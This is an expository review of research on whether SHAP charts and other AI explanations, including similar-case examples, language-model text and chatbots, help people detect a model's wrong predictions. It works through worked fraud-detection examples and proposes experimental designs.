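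Meta-analyses have few experiments to pool. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 used terms such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those 253 (0.7% of all the papers) had tested an explanation with people.

The true share is probably higher. The search required particular word combinations in the title or abstract, and these did not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of research. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had an evaluation with users. They also point out that even if their own figure were ten times too low, the true share would be only 7%.

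Not all of the 128 papers test whether people make better decisions. In many, the researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between it and an obviously worse alternative. Some relied on two or three experts, and 13 did not report how many people took part.

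## Why a SHAP explanation may not expose a wrong prediction

Comparing people's accuracy with and without a SHAP chart doesn't show why the chart made so little difference. The bars may add no information about the true outcome beyond what users could get from the rest of the screen. Users may misread the bars, or read them correctly and still not know how the model works. They may also accept a wrong prediction because the reasons for it sound sensible. The remedy depends on the cause, because training can correct a misunderstanding but can't supply missing information.

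### What an ideal reasoner would learn from the bars

Software calculates SHAP values from the case, the model and the background data. Someone who had all three could calculate the values themselves, so they would learn nothing new from a chart of them.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a more general version of this. Their ideal reasoner sees a case's features $x$ and the model's prediction $\hat{y}$, knows how often each combination of the two goes with each outcome $s$, and always makes the best decision given that knowledge. An explanation $z$ is a function of $x$ and $\hat{y}$, so it cannot change the probability of any outcome for someone who already has both:

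$$p(s\mid x,\hat{y},z)=p(s\mid x,\hat{y})$$

Seeing the chart therefore doesn't change the reasoner's probability that the prediction is right, or their best decision. Methods that sample feature groups add random noise to the bars, but that noise is also unrelated to the outcome.

The same argument also makes the prediction redundant for an ideal reasoner who sees all of the model's inputs, because the model calculates $\hat{y}$ from $x$. But real people often need the prediction. In the income task run by Alufaisan and colleagues, for example, people were more accurate when they saw predictions. So SHAP can still help, but only people who fall short of the ideal, by showing them something they could not work out from the features on their own.

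According to Guo and colleagues, working out what all the features of a case imply takes effort, and a few importance scores may be easier to use. A SHAP chart can also show users how the model works, which they normally don't know. This is useful if they know something about the world that is missing from the model.

### When the user knows that a reason is wrong

Suppose a merchant's model flags 100 payments as fraudulent. It was trained on data from last year, when a gang was having stolen goods delivered to one postcode. Police have since arrested the gang, and the analyst who reviews the alerts has read about the arrests.

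Of the 100 flagged payments, 60 are for deliveries to that postcode. In 40 of these, the postcode accounts for nearly all of the high score, and only 4 of those 40 are fraudulent. The other 20 score high mainly for other reasons, such as a mismatch between the names on the card and the account, and 14 of them are fraudulent. Of the 40 payments for deliveries elsewhere, 28 are fraudulent.

| What the analyst does | Correct decisions |
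|---|---|
| Accepts every alert | 46 of 100 |
| Rejects every alert for the postcode | 70 of 100 |
| Rejects only alerts with a dominant bar for the postcode | 78 of 100 |

Knowing about the arrests adds 24 correct decisions even without SHAP. The chart adds another 8 by showing which alerts depend on the outdated pattern. An ideal reasoner would do at least as well without the chart by studying the names, accounts and amounts, but few analysts could do that for hundreds of payments a day.

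Now suppose an honest customer moves house and orders a $3,000 laptop, and the model flags the payment as fraud. The chart has large bars for the new address and the high amount. Both are good reasons for suspicion, since most payments like this are fraudulent, so the analyst has no objection to them even though the alert is wrong. A thief's payment with the same features would produce the same bars, as happened with the two people in the invented income model. To tell the two payments apart, the analyst needs information from outside the chart, which a phone call to the customer could provide.

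Many participants in earlier experiments were in the second situation. The students tested by Weerts and colleagues and the crowdworkers tested by Zhang and colleagues had only general knowledge to add, which is enough to explain why SHAP did not make them more accurate. A lack of additional information may also explain the fraud analysts' results, even though they had professional experience and saw more data than the six features in the chart. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, in which case the analysts knew little that was missing from the model.

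Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to let users check the answer. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if people can use them to verify the AI's recommendation, as they could with a worked solution to a maze. Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can help without revealing anything directly about the outcome. A general warning that a model is unreliable doesn't verify any single prediction, but it may lead people to make better use of what they know. This is a fair objection to making verification a strict requirement, but it hardly applies to SHAP, because the bars for a single case contain no such warning.

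### Information that people have not already used

An explanation can be informative and still be useless to people who have already taken the information into account. Guo and colleagues propose checking this before testing any explanations. Researchers first collect people's unaided decisions $A$, then calculate how well an ideal reasoner could do with only those decisions, and how much better with the explanation as well:

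$$R_{A,Z}-R_A$$

Here $R$ is the best average result anyone could achieve with the information in the subscript. If the difference is close to zero, the explanation contains almost no information beyond what people have already used. It could still help by drawing their attention to something else in the case.

They applied the method to two older studies. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which people do badly without help. LIME heatmaps, which highlight the influential words, contained useful information that people had missed, and raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. Nearly all the explanations added no information to people's own decisions, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points.

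This pattern fits the information account, but one result from the hotel reviews does not. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10), so most of the benefit may have come from the highlighting itself, perhaps because it made people read more carefully. The analysis also came after the results of both studies were known, so the method has not yet been shown to predict where an explanation will help.

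*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with SHAP in a preregistered experiment. 421 online participants each estimated the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers renamed two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values, so participants could see the numbers but did not know what they meant.

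One model used all six features and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs so that both models had an average error of about 14%. The first model's predictions therefore contained more information that people lacked, but were no more accurate. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw SHAP values, and some saw SHAP values with certain features highlighted. The researchers chose the highlights by using true prices and other people's earlier guesses to find where the model's prediction contained information that people tended to miss.

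| Model with all six features | Reduction in participants' error (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 points (5.50 to 6.42) |
| Prediction and SHAP | 5.88 points (5.47 to 6.28) |
| Prediction, SHAP and highlights | 6.94 points (6.50 to 7.38) |

Showing people ordinary SHAP values with the prediction had no detectable benefit over showing the prediction alone, even though the model had information that people could not use by themselves. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the 95% interval for their difference is roughly −0.7 to +0.5 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. A SHAP bar can show that Feature Y lowers the predicted price by $6,200, but it doesn't help people judge whether $6,200 is the right amount.

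The highlights reduced the error by about another point. They may have done this only by encouraging people to follow the model, and the experiment had no placebo version with random highlights to test that. But with the four-feature model, the error fell by only 5.31 points with highlights, while the published averages imply a drop of about 6.3 points without them. If highlights helped merely by attracting attention, we would expect them to help with both models, although participants probably saw fewer of them with the four-feature model.

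Guo and colleagues designed the task to give the six-feature model an advantage, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They measured the size of people's errors, not whether people could tell good predictions from bad ones. The experiment is still the best direct evidence for the information account, because adding information about where people go wrong helped when SHAP values alone did not.

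### Reading a chart is easier than understanding a model

Useful information helps people less when they misread it or give it the wrong weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the value a signal would have if people used it optimally from what they actually gain. Several studies have tested how well people understand SHAP, and their results seem to conflict because the questions differed.

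Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, report the most favourable results. They showed 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, the output of a tool for diagnosing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) for real patients, with and without SHAP values. The clinicians interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). They said every time that SHAP improved their understanding of how the algorithm had reached its result, and all 30 preferred the version with SHAP.

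Clinicians can therefore learn to read the bars. But the main outcomes were correct reading and self-reported understanding, neither of which requires noticing that a result is wrong.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) examines whether people who study explanations of individual predictions learn how the model behaves in general or only think they do. Psychologists call this mistaken sense of understanding an illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people are often sure they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it.

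Participants played the role of private lenders on a loan website. A table showed 16 loan requests with the predicted risk of default for each, and coloured each feature red or blue according to its SHAP value. Participants could also load other requests, or edit the features of an invented request to see how the prediction changed. Forty participants, recruited through a university mailing list, worked with a moderator present, and 107 crowdworkers did the task alone.

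Participants rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the model's features, a 4 meant they knew the features' relative importance, and a 7 meant they also knew the exact effects of individual values and how features interacted.

| Time of rating | With moderator | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| After studying predictions without SHAP | Not asked | 4.33 |
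| After exploring SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test's eight questions asked participants to predict the model's output for new loan requests and to pick the request with the highest or lowest predicted risk. On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 questions correctly and the crowdworkers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. These scores are low, although some wrong answers were close. For example, when participants had to choose among five ranges of risk, picking the range next to the correct one counted as wrong.

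The moderated group's earlier fall in ratings is better evidence of an illusion than the fall after a bad test result, because nobody had yet told these participants that they were wrong. Just trying to write an explanation made them less confident, and almost half lowered their rating by at least one point. The crowdworkers hardly changed their ratings at that stage. They had spent less than four minutes exploring the SHAP values, compared with almost ten in the moderated group.

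The experiment shows that a user's claim to understand a model after seeing SHAP is weak evidence of understanding, so the clinicians' unanimous reports are weak evidence too. It doesn't show whether SHAP improved actual understanding, because everyone who took the test had already seen the SHAP values. The crowdworkers' small rise from 4.33 to 4.75 could also be due to extra time with the model.

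Six of the moderated participants thought aloud. Some expected each feature to push the risk steadily in one direction and called the AI illogical when it did not. Others invented a rule from two features and missed the influence of a third. Someone who misunderstands the model in these ways while checking alerts may reject a correct prediction because the explanation looks odd.

### Faithful explanations and trained users

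People can misunderstand a model even when the explanation is accurate. In the forward simulation experiment by Baer and colleagues, 51 people saw highlighting that perfectly matched the simulated AI's reasoning, but only 23 of them predicted at least 80% of its decisions correctly. Of those 23, 12 could describe the rule the AI followed, nine described a wrong rule, and two found no pattern.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. When the highlighting was 55% correct, they correctly predicted 52.5% of the AI's decisions, barely better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The task was abstract, and the highlighting marked part of the curve without showing which class it supported. A SHAP chart is easier to read in this respect because its colours show the direction of each effect. The simulated AI was also always right, so participants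 had no mistakes to find.

Professional training does not seem to solve the problem either. Chromik and colleagues cite *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took the charts of interpretability tools at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. That task is closer to spotting wrong predictions than most comprehension tests are, although finding a flaw in a whole data set is different from finding an error in a single case.

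In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 23 data scientists as they used SHAP charts and any other methods they liked to explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The participants then answered ten questions about the data and the model. The 11 novices got 80.9% right and the 12 experts got 74.2% right. Average confidence was about 6 out of 7 in both groups.

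With groups this small, the difference between novices and experts could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval runs from 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 in the novices'. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference to working style. Novices examined the SHAP charts thoroughly and let them guide their exploration, while experts started with their own hypotheses and only skimmed the charts. The experts' approach may be better for catching a model's mistakes, since they had expectations to compare with the charts, but the questions did not test this.

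There is good evidence for the comprehension account's claim that people overestimate how well they know a model. The evidence that this makes them miss wrong predictions is much weaker, because none of these studies measured whether people who understood a model better also caught more of its errors on individual cases. In the fraud example, the analyst needs to read one bar and remember one news story, and could do both without being able to predict the model's next score. Poor comprehension is also unlikely to fully explain the 2019 results, since those students knew some machine learning.

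### Reasons that sound right

People who understand a chart still have to decide whether the reasons it shows are good. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) argues that users' own beliefs matter most at this step. A feature attribution shows how the model weighs the features. To find a mistake, the user has to compare this with how the features should count, which the chart does not show.

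The researchers asked 26 people, most with machine learning experience, to think aloud while guessing either incomes from census data or professions from short biographies. Each person judged 16 cases alone, then again with AI help. Half the cases came with LIME explanations and half with examples of similar cases. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong more often than normal, in 6 of the 16.

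Participants overrode the AI for three reasons. Some already had a firm view of the answer. For example, one person ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew hauling private goods pays well. Others thought the explanation gave a feature too much weight or missed how two features combined. Some doubted the prediction because they suspected a general limitation of the AI.

People with a firm view sometimes decided without looking at the explanation. Those who were unsure studied it more closely and tended to accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong with the explanation. One participant spent a long time on the LIME chart for an unfamiliar occupation, said it "doesn't seem unbelievable to me", and accepted the AI's prediction. So the people who relied most on the explanation knew the least about the case and were the least able to check it.

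An explanation can also change the beliefs that people use to check it. Chen and colleagues observed participants revising their views about a feature after they saw how much weight the AI gave it. Someone who learns from one chart that age matters a lot may accept the next prediction because it gives age a lot of weight. Their opinion is then no longer an independent check on the model.

The feature-based explanations did not make participants more accurate than they had been alone, and participants followed some of the AI's wrong predictions. But nobody saw predictions without explanations, so the study cannot separate the effect of the LIME charts from that of the predictions. Only 26 people judged wrong predictions with LIME, three each, for a total of 78 decisions. Thinking aloud may also have made participants more careful than usual. Their comments are more useful than the accuracy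 figures, because they show how a sensible person can come to agree with a wrong prediction.

Two other studies give only indirect evidence of the same process, because neither measured how plausible participants found each reason. The students in the 2019 study used SHAP to check whether the reasons for a score looked sensible. In the job-applicant experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, the charts kept people's judgments closer to inaccurate scores.

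### How much a plausible reason is worth

It can be reasonable to accept a prediction because its reasons seem plausible. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and users would find the reasons odd for 10% of its right predictions and 20% of its wrong ones. Odd reasons are then twice as common among wrong predictions as among right ones, but most predictions are right whether their reasons seem odd (8 of 12) or plausible (72 of 88).

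A user who rejects every prediction with odd reasons will reject 8 right predictions and 4 wrong ones. The user's accuracy will be 76%, compared with 80% from accepting every prediction. A plausible reason is hardly more informative, because it raises the probability that a prediction is right only from 80% to 82%.

If $\pi$ is the share of predictions that are right, rejecting those with odd reasons improves accuracy only if

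$$\frac{\text{share of wrong predictions with odd reasons}}{\text{share of right predictions with odd reasons}}>\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If a model is right 80% of the time, an odd reason makes a prediction more likely wrong than right only if odd reasons are more than four times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, they have to be more than 19 times as common. Users may therefore have good grounds for ignoring a reason that seems strange, unless they have specific knowledge that it is wrong, like the analyst who knew about the arrests. A weaker warning can be worth acting on if missing an error costs much more than a false alarm, as with the fraud costs used by Amarasinghe and colleagues.

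Researchers could measure this ratio without testing anyone's decisions. They would ask people who know the subject to rate the reasons for a few hundred predictions, without showing them the outcomes, and then compare the share of wrong predictions that had odd reasons with the share of right ones that did. A ratio close to 1 would mean that plausibility is no guide to correctness, so checking the reasons more carefully would not help people spot wrong predictions.

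### Separating the three explanations

The three accounts can all be partly true, and the usual comparison of people with and without SHAP cannot separate them. An experiment can separate them by also varying what people know, how well they understand the model, or how plausible the reasons are.

| Suspected problem | What the researcher changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Half the participants learn a relevant fact that the model lacks | SHAP helps people who have the fact and nobody else |
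| Poor understanding | Half the participants practise predicting the model's output | SHAP helps people who have practised and nobody else |
| Plausible reasons | Some wrong predictions have plausible reasons and others have odd ones | With SHAP, people accept more of the plausible mistakes and fewer of the odd ones |

All three tests need a comparison group without SHAP. In the fraud example, learning about the arrests greatly improved the analyst's decisions without a chart. If researchers gave everyone a chart and found that people who knew about the arrests did better, they would be measuring the value of that fact. The evidence for SHAP is how much better people do with both the fact and the chart than with the fact alone.

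In the test of plausible reasons, wrong predictions with plausible reasons and those with odd reasons should have similar confidence scores, since otherwise people may be responding to the score. The experiment should also include right predictions with odd reasons, or participants can do well by rejecting anything strange. Baer and colleagues suggest separately varying whether the AI is right and whether the explanation describes the AI correctly. This would show what people do when a faithful explanation exposes a flawed pattern, which is when SHAP ought to be most useful.

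The training test is the hardest to run well because some participants will probably never learn to predict the model. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, twenty practice rounds with feedback were not enough for more than half of the people who saw perfectly faithful highlighting. Excluding people who don't learn would leave only the quickest learners in the trained group, and they might have caught more errors even without training. Keeping everyone in their assigned group avoids this problem, but it makes the average effect smaller, so the study needs a larger sample.

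## Other forms of explanation tested for the same purpose

Other kinds of explanation might work better than SHAP charts, which have had disappointing results. Researchers have tried showing people similar cases, written explanations and chatbots, and have compared easy cases with hard ones and doctors with lay people. An explanation helps people judge predictions if those who see it reject more of the model's wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones. Of these alternatives, only a set of well-chosen examples clearly did so, and the comparison group in that experiment saw other examples, not a SHAP chart or a prediction with no explanation.

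### Examples of similar cases

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 online participants to check a model that recognizes handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. Participants saw a digit, the model's prediction, and three training images of the predicted digit. They then rated how correct the prediction was from 1 to 5. Half of the 36 predictions were correct.

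One group saw nearest neighbours, the training images that the model treats as most similar to the new one. The other group saw images chosen by a new method, which first builds a prototype of each digit from the median value of every pixel. It then uses LIME and SAGE, a relative of SHAP that measures importance across a whole data set, to find the regions that matter most for that digit. Finally, it picks the three training images with the lowest value of

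$$L=\rho\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert M^i\odot(N-P)\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is a training image, $P$ is the prototype, each $M^i$ blanks out everything except one important region, and $\rho$ is a constant. The new image does not appear in this formula. As published, the method would therefore give the same three examples for every image that the model reads as a 4, which makes it something like a reference card of typical 4s.

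| | Nearest neighbours | Feature-guided examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of right predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Average rating of wrong predictions | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Judged incorrectly | 21% | 17% |
| Time per image | 15.7 s | 12.9 s |

People with the feature-guided examples were more doubtful of wrong predictions and just as confident in right ones (p = 0.003 for the difference between these effects). Half the predictions were wrong, so accepting more of them would not by itself have made people more accurate. Their trust in the system did not change significantly.

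The examples probably helped by showing participants what a 4 normally looks like, which they didn't know. A SHAP chart for the same image would mark the strokes that led the model to its answer, which is little use to someone who can't read the script. But some of the difference may have arisen because the nearest neighbours were misleading. If the model mistakes a badly written 1 for a 4, the image's nearest neighbours among the 4s will be the odd ones that look most like a 1, and they make the mistake look reasonable. Without a group that saw only the prediction, we can't tell whether the feature-guided examples were better than no explanation.

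Fraud has no typical appearance that a reference card could show, but analysts can still learn from past transactions. In 2019, Weerts and colleagues proposed showing fraud analysts similar past cases, which suits alert processing better than a SHAP chart does. If eight of the ten most similar alerts turned out to be honest purchases, an analyst has good reason to doubt the current one. A SHAP chart for a single case can't provide this evidence. The analysts in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues had asked for this kind of context. However, a well-calibrated confidence score may already contain much of the same information, so a test of past cases should show the score in both conditions.

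### Text written by language models

Many people find SHAP charts hard to read, and a language model can put them into words. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a software package that sends the SHAP values, the chart and a description of each feature to ChatGPT and returns a written explanation. Five lay people and two doctors rated the explanations for a model that predicts liver disease. On a scale from 1 to 5 for understandability, the lay people gave the chart alone an average of 1.55, the chart with generic text 2.64, and the chart with the package's text 3.28. The doctors' averages were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2.

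This is weak but believable evidence that text makes SHAP feel clearer. None of the seven participants had to judge whether a prediction was right. During development, ChatGPT sometimes confused the base value with the score of the case being explained, so Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions to the prompt. Anyone who tests such text should first check it against the chart, because participants who need the text are unlikely to notice an error in it.

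Clearer explanations may not change decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues in which people found written versions of SHAP explanations more convincing than the originals in 93% of cases. The written versions also greatly improved people's understanding of the model's reasoning but did not affect how often they agreed with the model.

In their own experiment, Marusich and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o predict whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass, and then write a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. These explanations were arguments for GPT-4o's own answers, whereas a written SHAP explanation describes a separate model's calculation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions.

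Participants followed the predictions more often with neutral text than with no text (p = 0.03). The increases with persuasive text were smaller and not significant, perhaps because people found the most extreme text unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some conditions more. Participants learned after each of the 20 cases whether they had been right, but this feedback was not enough to make the explanations useful.

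Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that written explanations improved accuracy slightly but did not clearly help people catch mistakes. Their 240 participants each judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. A language model gave them advice based on each car's photographs and technical details, and its advice was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the details alone. Half of these participants, and half of the others, saw written explanations.

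| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| Combined and separate advice | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| Combined advice with text | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| Combined and separate advice with text | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

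The text raised accuracy by 2.1 points for people who saw only the combined advice and by 3.8 points for people who also saw the separate advice. Mishra and colleagues call this an increase in "appropriate reliance", but they count every correct final decision as appropriate reliance, so they are measuring accuracy. The overall effect was significant in their planned one-sided test (p = 0.025) but would be borderline in a two-sided test.

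Nearly all the gain came from accepting more right advice. Averaged over both displays, participants accepted 69.9% of right advice without text and 74.6% with it. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without text and 37.7% with it. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice was 2.4 points wider with text, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p about 0.4). The published interval for overriding wrong advice with text runs from about 32% to 44%, so the study does not rule out a modest improvement or a larger loss.

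More worryingly, showing the separate advice made participants less likely to override wrong advice when the photographs and the details had led to the same conclusion. They overrode 25.0% of this wrong advice when they could see the agreement, compared with 37.5% when it was hidden. Agreement did not indicate that the advice was correct, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate conclusions agreed. Visible disagreement hardly changed participants' decisions. People may have treated the two conclusions as independent opinions, although both came from the same language model.

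The 63 doctors who saw SHAP with a clinical explanation also followed advice more closely, but the used-car study included wrong advice, so it can show the harm of following advice more closely when it is wrong.

### Explanations in conversation

Unlike a chart, which shows everyone the same thing, a chatbot can respond to what a particular person wants to know. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 participants who judged ten loan applicants. Participants first answered alone, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time.

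The comparison group saw only the prediction. A second group had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including SHAP, a tool for changing the applicant's details, and one that showed the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Three more groups used the same tools through chatbots. The basic chatbot offered fixed questions, the second also referred to the features that participants had given as their own reasons, and the third used a language model to answer questions in free text.

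| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Basic chatbot | Chatbot with user's reasons | Language model chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Switched when wrong and the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
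| Average time for the study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

Every form of explanation made people significantly more likely to give up a right answer when the AI disagreed. Only the basic chatbot made them significantly more likely to switch from a wrong answer to a right one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups (p = 0.059), and all five did worse than someone who accepted every prediction would have done.

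People who used the language model chatbot were the worst at keeping right answers, significantly worse than people who used the dashboard. They were also worse at naming the features that mattered most to the AI's predictions according to SHAP. The fluent conversation may have made them feel more strongly that they had checked the prediction, while leaving them knowing less about how the AI worked. He et al. suspect an illusion of understanding, which would also fit what Chromik et al. found with SHAP alone.

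The size of these effects is uncertain. The AI was right about seven of the ten applicants, so each participant saw only three wrong predictions. The fourth row counts a wrong prediction only if the participant's first answer was right. The researchers added the language model chatbot as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. Because participants could use five tools, the study also can't show how much of the harm came from SHAP.

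A smaller experiment had more encouraging results about how well people can work with a flawed model, but not about how much chatbots help them. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals on too little data, so that it learned implausible patterns such as higher demand in strong winds. Their 42 participants saw charts of how each feature affected the prediction. They practised with feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. During practice, one group could ask a language model for help and the other could read fixed questions and answers.

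On new cases, the model was off by 121 rentals on average and the participants by 99. The participants also identified 33% of the regions where the model was weak, twice as many as they would have by guessing. This is close to how SHAP was supposed to help, because the charts showed patterns that people could recognise as wrong from everyday experience. But the study had no group without charts, so feedback and common knowledge about cycling may have been enough to produce these results, especially since the researchers had told everyone that the model was imperfect.

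Average error was similar with the two kinds of assistance, at 101 rentals for the chatbot and 98 for the fixed text. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change this. However, their published test statistic implies a 95% interval in which the chatbot's average error could be anywhere from about 10 rentals lower than the fixed text's to 15 higher, so either one could still be usefully better. They plan a larger study that includes a group without assistance.

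### Easy and hard decisions

If people can check an explanation only when they know something about the right answer, explanations should help most with easy cases. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 participants, who read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. All participants saw an AI's prediction, and 97 also saw LIME highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

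The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a share $a$ of them chose the most popular answer, the difficulty of the biography was

$$d=1-\frac{a-0.2}{0.8}$$

A biography's difficulty is 0 if everyone chooses the same profession and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 60% choose the same profession, the difficulty is 0.5. Because difficulty measures disagreement, a biography also counts as easy if nearly everyone chooses the same wrong profession.

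For easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than people without them. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased (p = 0.039), and the published coefficients imply that it disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5. On the hardest biographies, people with highlights accepted slightly more mistakes. The researchers suggest using explanations to supervise many easy automated decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. An analyst who reviews only the cases where a model is unsure would benefit less from explanations.

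Participants also judged 14 correct predictions, but the researchers did not analyse those answers. It is therefore unclear whether the highlights made people better at spotting mistakes or just more sceptical of easy predictions in general. Comparing how often the two groups accepted the correct predictions would help to settle this without new data.

The p-value also makes the pattern across difficulty levels look more certain than it is. The pattern is based on 14 wrong predictions, and the statistical model accounted for differences between people but not for other differences between biographies. When the researchers measured accuracy instead of agreement with the AI on the same predictions, the change with difficulty was not significant (p = 0.118). They had also chosen AI mistakes that most people in a preliminary test did not make, so these were probably easier to catch than typical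 mistakes.

### Doctors and lay people

How easy a case is depends on who is judging it. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports experiments in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with the help of an AI. Participants saw the AI's prediction alone, with images of similar conditions, or with an explanation written by a language model.

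Lay people followed the written explanations whether the AI was right or wrong. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), right predictions with written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than right predictions alone did. Wrong predictions lowered it by 14.6% alone and by 21.1% with a written explanation. People also became more confident in wrong answers. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that participants often found vague or generic reasons more convincing.

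The doctors were much harder to mislead, though Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* notes that clinical training did not completely remove the effect. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures combine right and wrong predictions, so they do not show whether the doctors rejected more of the AI's mistakes. The explanations did make the doctors' confidence better match whether they were right, which could help them decide when to ask for a second opinion.

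Orson Xu, who led the research, says in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the same explanation "can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The evidence that it misleads beginners is stronger than the evidence that it helps experts, because the doctors' confidence became better calibrated but their accuracy did not improve. Expertise seems to keep people from being misled by a persuasive explanation, but it doesn't seem to make the explanation useful to them.

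People also relied on the AI more when they saw the explanation before forming their own opinion, according to HospiMedica. This fits the earlier experiment with veterinary radiologists.

### Simulated users as a first screen

Testing each of these alternatives on people is expensive. A cheaper first step is to train an algorithm to do the participants' task from the information they would see, as *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* did for the fraud task. The researcher trains one such simulated user for each condition, using a large set of past cases with known outcomes. For SHAP, one would receive the case and the confidence score, and another would also receive the SHAP values. The researcher then compares how well they separate right predictions from wrong ones on new cases.

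In the invented example of the outdated postcode pattern, suppose the algorithm learns from alerts raised after the arrests, when investigators already know which payments were fraudulent. If it receives only the alert and the postcode, it can match the 70 correct decisions of the analyst who had no SHAP chart. If it also receives the postcode's SHAP value, it can match the 78 correct decisions of the analyst who had the chart.

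The bars would therefore be worth testing on people. But a more powerful algorithm given all the details of each payment might reach 78 without the bars, so the result depends on which details the algorithm receives and how complicated its rules can be. A simple algorithm given the details that people look at is a fairer stand-in for a busy analyst, and the researcher should try several algorithms.

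If the SHAP values make no difference to any of these algorithms, a large user study is harder to justify. It may still be worthwhile if the users know things that are not in the data. For example, an analyst who had read about the arrests could use the SHAP bars straight away, whereas an algorithm trained only on earlier alerts would have learned that the postcode is a good sign of fraud.

A good result can also be misleading, because the algorithm may need thousands of labelled cases to learn a rule that no participant would discover in an hour. It also uses every number it receives, while people skim. A simulated user of this kind also can't show whether an explanation is persuasive. In the used-car experiment, an algorithm trained on the outcomes would have learned to give no weight to whether the photographs and the technical details agreed, but people who could see that agreement accepted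 more of the wrong advice.
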